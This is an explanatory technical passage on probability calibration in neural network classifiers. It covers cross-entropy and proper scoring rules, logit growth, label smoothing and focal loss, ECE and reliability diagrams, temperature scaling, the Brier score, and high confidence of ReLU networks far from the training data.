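### The cross-entropy loss and its gradient

Nothing so far justifies calling the softmax outputs probabilities, because the softmax would also turn the logits of an untrained network with random weights into positive numbers that add up to 1. Any connection between these numbers and how often the network is right has to come from training, specifically from the loss.

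The cross-entropy loss for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class c:

L = −log p_c

The loss is −log 0.844 = 0.17 if the photograph shows a cat and −log 0.042 = 3.17 if it shows a rabbit. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

To find out how training changes the logits, substitute the softmax formula into the loss:

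L = −z_c + log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The derivative of the second term with respect to zₖ is e^(zₖ) divided by the sum, which is pₖ. The first term contributes −1 if k is the correct class and nothing otherwise. So

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ, the target, is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For the photograph of a cat, the derivatives are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Gradient descent therefore raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. If the animal is a rabbit, they are 0.844, 0.114 and −0.958, a much stronger correction that falls mainly on "cat" and "rabbit". Backpropagation starts from these differences. The derivative for the weights of class k, for instance, is (pₖ − yₖ) times h.

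Because of this simple formula, cross-entropy strongly corrects the worst mistakes, while squared error, the older loss, barely corrects them. Suppose a single sigmoid output, p, is 0.001 when the right answer is 1. With cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the logit is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999. With the squared error (1 − p)², it is −2p(1 − p)², or about −0.002, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. Bridle called softmax and the logarithmic loss "natural partners".

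### Why the loss is lowest at the true probability

Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of one blurred image, and the people who labelled them chose A 70 times and B 30 times. The inputs are identical, so the network has to give all 100 the same probability p of being A. For the logit of A, the derivative is p − 1 on the 70 copies with label A and p on the other 30. The total is

70(p − 1) + 30p = 100p − 70

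This is zero at p = 0.7. Below 0.7 gradient descent raises the logit, and above 0.7 it lowers it. The average loss, −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), confirms the result:

| p | Loss when the label is A | Loss when the label is B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

Going from 0.7 to 0.99 reduces the loss by 0.35 on each of the 70 copies but adds 3.4 on each of the 30.

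Some plausible losses behave differently. If the penalty were the distance between p and the label, the average would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. Training would then push the network towards certainty about an image that the labellers disagreed on.

Statisticians call a penalty that avoids this problem a proper scoring rule. Let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when the forecast is the distribution P and outcomes follow the distribution Q. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a rule is proper if

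S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for all P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. In other words, a forecaster who believes Q can't do better on average by announcing anything else. The idea came out of weather forecasting, where Brier in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. His squared penalty is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic one. For the logarithmic penalty, the excess over the minimum is the sum of q log(q/p) over the classes, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example it is 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154 at p = 0.9. The remaining 0.611 comes from the disagreement between the labels, and no choice of p can remove it.

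The result also holds for a classifier, which makes a separate forecast for each input. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that, for a strictly proper rule, the average penalty over all pairs of inputs and labels is lowest only when the forecast for each input matches the true conditional distribution, except possibly on inputs with zero total probability. The conditional probability of A for a given input is the share of A among cases that produce exactly that input.

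Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs that a network's outputs estimate the probability of each class given the input when training minimizes squared error or cross-entropy. They were responding to a common belief that any output not close to 0 or 1 meant the network needed more training, when it may simply mean that the classes overlap. In simulations with a single input number and known true probabilities, a network with 24 hidden units came close to the right values, and its outputs added up to about 1 although nothing forced them to. With fewer units or less data, the estimates got worse.

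### The conditions

The proofs apply to a network with the lowest possible average loss over the whole population of cases. A real network's outputs will match the true probabilities only if the network has enough flexibility and training data, training finds good weights, and the cases the network is used on come from the same population as the training data.

The last condition can fail even when the inputs look familiar. Suppose a network learns to detect a disease from scans, half of which show the disease, and a clinic then uses the network to screen patients, one in a hundred of whom has the disease. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 among the training scans. If diseased scans and healthy scans each look as they did in training, the odds in the clinic are 9 × (1/99), or about 0.09, a probability of about 8 per cent. Richard and Lippmann list this kind of correction among the benefits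 of treating outputs as probabilities, but someone has to know the new rate and apply it.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model with too little flexibility. The single input, x, is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in class 0 and between −1 and 3 in class 1, and the classes are equally common. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, exactly 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression, which is a network with no hidden layers and a sigmoid output, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5. The model's probabilities are wrong even though the data and optimization are perfect and the loss is strictly proper.

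A network can be calibrated even if its outputs are far from the true probability for each input. Calibrated means that among the cases to which it gives 0.7, for instance, 70 per cent belong to the class. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a two-class predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its outputs with other numbers would lower the average loss. For example, if only 70 per cent of the cases with an output of 0.9 belong to the class, replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the loss. They also prove an approximate version that allows only smooth replacement rules. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this line of results to more than two classes.

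A deep network could use a few extra layers to carry out a smooth replacement. So if training has found all the easy reductions in loss, the network should be close to calibrated, although it may be far from the lowest possible loss. This step is heuristic, as Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge. Logistic regression fails in the example because it has no spare layers. The argument also requires a low loss on new cases, whereas training lowers the loss on the training examples.

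### Why logits keep growing

In real collections of photographs, hardly any image appears twice. A training set is more likely to contain 100 different blurred images, 70 labelled A and 30 labelled B, than 100 copies of one blurred image. A flexible network can distinguish them by accidental details, such as a speck in one corner. It can then give each image a probability near 1 for the label it happens to have, which reduces the average loss from 0.611 towards zero. Cross-entropy is still proper, but minimising it now leads the network to match the label frequencies in the training set, where each image has one label 100 per cent of the time.

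The loss never reaches zero. For the photograph of a cat, it is 0.17 with logits of (4, 2, 1), 0.02 with logits twice as large and 0.003 with logits three times as large. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the training loss without changing any predictions. Larger weights can therefore always reduce the loss a little further, so no set of weights is best. Neural collapse develops during this phase of training, after the network has learned to classify every training example correctly.

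How far gradient descent goes along this path is the subject of Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They consider a linear classifier whose training examples a flat boundary can separate, and prove that the weights after t steps are approximately

w(t) ≈ ŵ log t

The fixed vector ŵ gives the direction of the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The logarithm can be seen in a simple case with one weight w and a loss of e^(−w). Each step adds an amount proportional to e^(−w), so growth slows as w rises. For small steps, w grows logarithmically, meaning that it rises by a constant amount each time t doubles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the distinction between scale and direction essential here. The direction of the weights, which determines which class gets the highest logit,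 settles down, while their scale, which determines the confidence, keeps growing.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 passes through the data:

| | After 50 passes | After 400 passes | After 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
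| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

As training went on, the network made fewer mistakes on the validation images, but its loss more than doubled. The loss rose because larger logits made the remaining mistakes more confident. If the 8.9 per cent of images it misclassified account for nearly all of the final loss, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of around two in a million for the correct class.

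Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and advise developers to use the error rate to decide whether to stop training. That is good advice if only the predicted class matters, but this network did get worse for anyone who wants to use its probabilities.

The proof covers linear classifiers, and it extends to a deep network only if a single layer is learning and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. The weights also grow slowly. In the experiment, 80 times as many passes through the data only doubled their length, and developers can limit the growth by stopping training early or penalizing large weights. The amount of data also matters. Błasiok and colleagues point out that earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets completely, whereas many current networks train on so much data that their training loss is practically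 the same as their loss on new cases. A network that trains on each example only once has little opportunity to memorize its label.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is one way to stop the growth. It replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with 1 − ε + ε/K and each target of 0 with ε/K, where K is the number of classes and ε is a small number. A typical ε is 0.1, according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026). With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

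The derivative with respect to a logit is still the probability minus the target. Once the probability of the correct class rises above 0.91, the derivative for its logit becomes positive and gradient descent lowers that logit. The loss is now lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by a finite amount, log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5.

The same mechanism can overshoot. Take the 100 identical images again, with two classes and ε = 0.1. The target for A is 0.95 on the 70 images with that label and 0.05 on the other 30, so the loss is lowest at

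0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

The true figure is 0.7, and minimizing unsmoothed cross-entropy would have given that value. The distortion is larger for clear cases. In the ten-class example, an image whose label is never in doubt should get a probability of 1 for its class, but the loss is lowest at 0.91. If training reached these minimum points exactly, one could recover the true probability by subtracting ε/K from the network's output and dividing by 1 − ε, since (0.68 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.7. A real network also memorizes some of its training labels, which pushes the probabilities the other way by an unknown amount.

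Smoothing also treats all inputs and all wrong classes alike. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) object that a fixed rule counteracts only overconfidence, although the network may be underconfident about some training examples. They adjust the smoothing for each example, partly according to the length of its representation, and report better calibration on several image collections. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) criticizes equal targets for wrong classes because they erase the relationships between classes. For example, a photograph of a husky gets the same small target for "wolf" as for "teapot". Its method lets the network adjust how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

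### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the targets at 0 and 1 and gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well:

L = −(1 − p_c)^γ log p_c

With γ = 0, the focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its usual loss, because (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The focal loss was designed to work well when some classes are much rarer than others, but it also weakens the push towards extreme confidence without removing it. If the network can fit every training label, the loss still falls as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so there is no finite stopping point of the kind that label smoothing creates.

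*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. For the 100 identical images and γ = 2, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.58 instead of 0.7. If 90 of the labels were A, it would be lowest at about 0.69. The most probable class still gets the highest score, so a network at the minimum would make the best possible predictions but with the wrong confidence. The paper also shows that whenever the network's top score is above 0.5, it is lower than the true probability, unless that probability is exactly 1. When there are many classes and the top score is low, it can also be higher than the true probability.

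This seems to contradict an earlier finding, which they discuss, that networks trained with focal loss have reliable confidence scores. They attribute that reliability to two offsetting errors, since deep networks tend to be overconfident after training and focal loss lowers their scores. They also derive a formula that converts the scores that minimize focal loss into the true probabilities. But if the scores were reliable only because the two errors cancelled, the formula would undo the lowering and leave the overconfidence, so whether it helps a particular network has to be checked on examples outside the training set.

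## When a classifier says 90 per cent, how often is it right?

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when a network outputs the true probabilities, but if the network is trained on limited data, its outputs can be far from them. So people have to measure whether a score of 0.9 means the network is right nine times out of ten. They take inputs the network did not train on, pick out the predictions with a confidence of about 0.9, and count how many are correct.

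### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A classifier is calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

The vertical bar means "among the cases where". A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence scores suggest, and underconfident if it is right more often.

No finite test can check this for every p, because hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence. The usual solution is to group similar scores and draw a reliability diagram:

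1. Run the classifier on labelled test inputs, and record the confidence of each prediction and whether it was right.
2. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.
3. Compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin.
4. Plot accuracy against confidence.

A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few predictions.

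### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins.

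| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| ECE | | | | 0.08 |

Researchers write this as 0.08 or 8 per cent. The classifier is right 75 times out of 100 and its average confidence is 0.83, so the overall difference is also 0.08. The two figures match because the classifier is overconfident in both bins. If it had been right on 32 of the 40 less confident predictions, its overall accuracy would have been 0.83, the same as its average confidence. But the ECE would have risen to 0.12, because it uses absolute values, so overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another.

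There is no agreed threshold for a good ECE. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, call anything below 10 per cent acceptable for less critical tasks, but say the standard depends on how much risk the user can tolerate.

### Why calibration differs from accuracy

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so calibration can only describe groups of predictions. A classifier can be calibrated without distinguishing between inputs at all.

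Suppose 30 of every 100 patients at a clinic have a disease. Classifier A gives every patient a 0.3 probability of being ill. It therefore predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.7 every time and is right 70 per cent of the time. Its ECE is zero, but it never identifies an ill patient. Classifier B gives every ill patient a probability of 0.6 and every healthy patient 0.4. All its predictions are right, but its confidence is always 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4.

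B is far more useful, and its fault is easier to repair. Someone who knows how often B has been right can replace each 0.6 with a number near 1. No adjustment to A's scores can separate the patients, because A gives them all the same score.

### Overconfidence in 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was no longer true. In one comparison, they used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network of a 1998 design, and the 110-layer ResNet-110 to classify CIFAR-100, a collection of small color photographs in 100 classes.

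| | LeNet-5 | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.1% | 72.2% |
| ECE | 4.85% | 16.53% |

The newer network was much more accurate but much worse calibrated, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. (If it was overconfident in every bin, the average confidence was about 89 per cent.)

Guo and colleagues then varied the design and training of their networks. The ECE grew when they added layers, made the layers wider, or used batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the current training batch. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the ECE, and kept reducing it well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. They claim only that these factors are associated with miscalibration, not that they cause it.

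Their explanation is that a network can overfit the loss without overfitting in accuracy. In one training run on CIFAR-100, they lowered the step size after 250 passes through the data, and the test error and test loss both dropped at once. The test loss then climbed while the test error kept falling. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10. It occurs because, as the previous section explained, logits keep growing after the network has fitted its training images. The effect of the weight penalty fits this account, since smaller weights limit the size of the logits.

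### Newer models

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would get worse as networks got larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families, using ImageNet, the 1,000-class photograph collection that AlexNet was built to classify. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the older models. Two of the best, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, use no convolutions.

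Within most families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE but made fewer mistakes. The amount of training data didn't explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet-based model first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After a simple correction for overall confidence, the versions' ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They therefore suspect that architecture matters most, although they did not isolate its effect.

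They also compared a more accurate model with a better-calibrated one from the same family, in a setting where the user can set aside the least confident predictions for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, and the better-calibrated model's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate model gave a lower overall penalty unless the user set aside more than about 70 per cent of cases. Because the difference in ECE was so small, this result doesn't show that calibration is unimportant in general.

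The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites another large analysis in which the same recent families were among the most accurate and best calibrated, but notes that the literature as a whole does not agree.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three still newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs on ImageNet. The newer models had higher ECEs because they were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network, was right on 86.2 per cent of the images but had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8 per cent and had an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77 per cent.

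These measurements are compatible with those in the 2021 study, although Hekler and colleagues present them as contradicting it. The vision transformer did well in both, and ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA came later. The new results do contradict the expectation that calibration will keep improving along with accuracy. They come from six models, one of each design, which also differ in their training data and methods. Label smoothing and similar techniques are a plausible cause of the underconfidence, since they lower the confidence at which the loss is smallest, but the study didn't test them separately.

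The ImageNet results also did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on breast ultrasound images, photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. On all four collections, the two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet) were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. The researchers think convolution suits standardized medical images because the relevant differences are often small and local. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment doesn't test it. The smallest collection has only 780 images, too few for a precise estimate of the ECE.

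Research published in 2026 supports the more general conclusion that networks can be either overconfident or underconfident, though it wasn't designed to repeat the ImageNet comparison. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that an unfamiliar network is overconfident. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues found that changing the loss function alone can make a network underconfident, or overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others. Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five large pre-trained models that forecast time series, a different task from image classification, and found no systematic tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

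Training on broad data first seems to improve calibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, with images ranging from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Classifiers adapted from foundation models (large models trained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. This is compatible with the finding that 300 million images were no better than 1.3 million, because that experiment compared different amounts of pre-training rather than pre-training with none.

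### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence after training. It divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

The photograph in the previous section had logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for rabbit.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Logit ÷ 2 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
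| Cat | 4 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. As T grows, all the probabilities approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes. As T approaches zero, the highest probability approaches 1. The predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same because dividing a list of numbers by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

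To choose T, developers freeze the network and minimize the cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. For an example whose correct class is c, the loss is

−z_c/T + log(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

Its derivative with respect to 1/T is −z_c + Σ pₖzₖ. The loss over the whole held-out set is therefore lowest when

average of z_c = average of Σ pₖzₖ

The left side is the average logit of the correct class, and the right side is what that average would be if the network's probabilities were true. Suppose 100 held-out photographs all have logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for rabbit, and 63 show cats, 23 dogs and 14 rabbits. The left side is 0.63 × 4 + 0.23 × 2 + 0.14 × 1 = 3.12. At T = 1 the right side is 3.65, so the network is overconfident. At T = 2 it is also 3.12, so 2 is the right temperature. Guo and colleagues report that the search for T takes a fraction of a second.

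The method works surprisingly well for something with a single adjustable number:

| Classifier | Data | ECE before | ECE after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | Guo and colleagues |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% | Guo and colleagues |
| Three-layer text network | News articles in 20 categories | 8.02% | 4.11% | Guo and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |
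| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | Hekler and colleagues |

ConvNeXt had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the vision transformer before temperature scaling, and a lower one afterwards. Most of its error was general underconfidence, which a single temperature can correct.

With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged. If a hospital sends a doctor the tenth of cases with the lowest confidence, the doctor sees the same cases before and after the correction. If the hospital instead sends every case with a confidence below 0.9, the correction changes which cases the doctor sees.

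### Other corrections after training

Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of held-out predictions in the same bin. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, 0.95 would become 0.85 and 0.65 would become 0.60. Isotonic regression is similar, but it also fits the bin boundaries and prevents corrected scores from falling as the original scores rise. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix of weights and adds biases, so every class's logit can affect every other.

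More flexible methods need more data. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 numbers to fit, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images from CIFAR-100 to fit them with. Matrix scaling raised ResNet-110's ECE from 16.53 to 25.49 per cent. Histogram binning lowered the ECE to 2.66 per cent, but it corrected each class separately, which changed some predictions and raised the error rate from 27.8 to 34.8 per cent.

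On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues got better results with an accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression and with splines, which are smooth fitted curves, than with temperature scaling. On the medical images, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable. The best correction therefore depends on the task, and developers need labelled examples from that task to identify it.

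A single temperature also can't fix errors that differ between confidence levels. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, found the largest gaps among the least confident predictions when the classes were balanced, and among moderately confident ones when some classes were much rarer than others. Their remedy is to vary the temperature with the rank of the prediction:

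T = a(1 − q) + b

Here q is the share of held-out predictions with the same or lower confidence, and a and b are two fitted positive numbers. If a and b are both 1, the most confident prediction gets a temperature of 1, a middling one 1.5, and the least confident nearly 2. The reported calibration errors are lower than those of existing methods on a wide range of tasks. But the formula always gives the least confident predictions the highest temperature, so it is better suited to a network whose low-confidence predictions are the most overconfident than to one with the opposite pattern.

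All these methods also depend on the held-out labels being correct. If 20 per cent of those labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right will appear to be right only 80 per cent of the time, and temperature scaling will make it underconfident. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found that corrections made after training are more sensitive to wrong labels than training is.

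### When the data change after the correction

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same source. To test what happens when the sources differ, Hekler and colleagues fitted each correction on clean images, then applied it to copies of the ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity.

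Without correction, the older models became more overconfident as the corruption got worse. The newer models also became less accurate, but their ECE fell. They started out underconfident, and corruption tends to reduce accuracy more than it reduces confidence, so the two errors partly cancelled. The lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that they handled bad images especially well.

Temperature scaling removes the first error but not the second. To illustrate the mechanism the researchers propose with invented numbers, suppose a model is right on 85 per cent of clean images with an average confidence of 0.75, and a temperature below 1 raises the confidence to 0.85. On corrupted images, its accuracy might drop to 60 per cent, its original confidence to 0.62 and its corrected confidence to 0.72. The correction has then widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.02 to 0.12. For the EVA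 model, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth. The other corrections also made EVA's calibration worse at both levels.

Corrections still helped ResNet and the older vision transformer on two collections of new, uncorrupted photographs, including one chosen to be hard to classify. The pattern for the newer models also disappeared on the skin photographs, where corruption raised the ECE of every design. Hekler and colleagues infer that the newer models' apparent robustness on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar images rather than from their architecture.

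Some changes in the data leave calibration intact. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) considers cases where the mix of inputs changes but the true probability for each input stays the same. It proves that the accuracy behind a given score is unchanged exactly when the average true probability among inputs with that score is unchanged. For example, suppose half the predictions at 0.8 are easy cases, which the classifier gets right 90 per cent of the time, and half are hard cases, which it gets right 70 per cent of the time. If easy cases grow to nine tenths of that group, the accuracy rises to 0.88 and the score is too low. If easy and hard cases stay equal in number, the score remains correct even if the inputs have changed in many other ways.

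People rarely know which kind of change they will face. Roschewitz and colleagues tested realistic ones, such as a new scanner or a different patient population. They found that adding a few images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures, to the held-out set made corrections work better under such changes. But methods that improved calibration on changed data often made it worse on familiar data.

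### Weaknesses of ECE

The choice of bins can make the ECE too low or too high. Suppose a bin covers scores from 0.8 to 1. Half its predictions have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92 per cent of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 88 per cent of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although every score in it is off by 0.10.

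Narrower bins would separate the two halves, but each bin would contain fewer predictions, so chance alone would produce gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions at 0.8, their accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 predictions, the average difference is about 0.01. Because the ECE uses absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling.

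The chance gaps are also larger when accuracy is near 50 per cent, so they inflate the ECE of less accurate models more. Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate models in one family could appear better or worse calibrated depending only on the number of bins. The 2017 and 2025 figures aren't strictly comparable either, because Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Hekler and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of predictions.

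The ECE also considers only the top class. Suppose a classifier gives each patient in a large group probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three diseases. If 60 per cent of them have the first disease and 40 per cent have the third, the top score is perfectly calibrated but the other two are badly wrong. A doctor deciding whether to test for the third disease needs the third score to be right. Dong and colleagues distinguish two stricter standards. Class-wise calibration requires the scores for each class, taken separately, to match how often that class occurs. Canonical calibration requires every class's frequency to match its probability among inputs that receive the same full list of probabilities. With many classes, canonical calibration is very hard to check because few inputs receive even similar lists.

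A classifier can also be well calibrated across a whole population but poorly calibrated for groups within it. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions at 0.9, of which 800 are for patients at one hospital and 200 are for patients at another. It is right 95 per cent of the time at the first hospital and 70 per cent of the time at the second. Overall it is right 90 per cent of the time, so the ECE is zero, but the scores for patients at the second hospital are far too high. Detecting this requires computing the calibration error for each hospital separately.

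Chakraborty and colleagues point out that rare confidence levels cause a similar problem, because the ECE weights each bin by its size. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is an alternative when the worst error matters. For one network in the 2017 study, DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 10.37 to 1.18 per cent but the maximum error only from 21.5 to 19.4 per cent. The maximum error is even more vulnerable to chance than the ECE, since it may come from a bin with very few predictions.

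All these measures count each prediction as right or wrong. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) objects that standard methods assume one correct label per input, although human labellers may disagree.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins and uses the probabilities of all the classes. It is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the correct answers:

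Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Here yᵢₖ is 1 if class k is the correct class for input i and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. With two classes, the sum counts each error twice, so it is simpler to use the probability of one class. In a group of cases that all get the probability q, and of which a share o belong to the class,

average squared error = (q − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures how mixed the group is, and is zero if the classifier has separated the classes completely. At the clinic, classifier A (0.3 for every patient) scores 0 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Classifier B (0.6 for the ill and 0.4 for the healthy) scores 0.4² + 0 = 0.16. Classifier B, which can tell the patients apart, therefore has the better Brier score, although A has the better ECE.

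Because the Brier score combines both terms, it isn't a pure measure of calibration. If we apply the formula to whether each prediction was right, the 100 predictions with an ECE of 0.08 score about 0.18, of which only 0.007 comes from miscalibration. A model with a better Brier score may simply be more accurate. To account for this, Minderer and colleagues used a linear regression to predict each model's Brier score from its error rate, then compared the residuals (actual minus predicted scores). The differences between families were largely the same as with the ECE. Hekler and colleagues report that their findings also held with the Brier score and the cross-entropy loss.

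## Does confidence fall when the input is unfamiliar?

Calibration tests mostly use inputs that belong to one of the classifier's classes. In use, a classifier may also receive an out-of-distribution input, which is a kind of input that its training data did not contain. For example, a network that learned digits might receive a letter. With K classes and no evidence for any of them, a sensible confidence would be about 1/K. Average confidence usually falls on unfamiliar inputs, but rarely that far. For ReLU networks, there is a proof that confidence rises towards 1 when the input is far enough from the training data.

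### Confidence far from the training data

The proof comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Take an input x and multiply all its numbers by a factor α. As α grows, the inputs αx form a ray that starts at the origin, where every number is zero, and runs outwards forever. The theorem says that confidence tends to 1 along almost every such ray. In outline:

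1. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and applies a single linear formula in each, as an earlier section explained.
2. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. A ray therefore can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
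3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change.
4. Let j be the class with the largest value of vₖ · x. Its lead over any other class k is α(vⱼ − vₖ) · x + (aⱼ − aₖ), which grows in proportion to α apart from a constant.
5. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so as every lead grows without limit, the probability of class j tends to 1.

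The word "almost" excludes rays on which two classes tie for the largest value. These rays make up a negligible share of all directions. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in any region.

With two classes, the confidence is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. If the difference is 0.5, the confidence is 0.62. For an input ten times farther out, the difference is 5 and the confidence is 0.993, if the constant is small enough to ignore.

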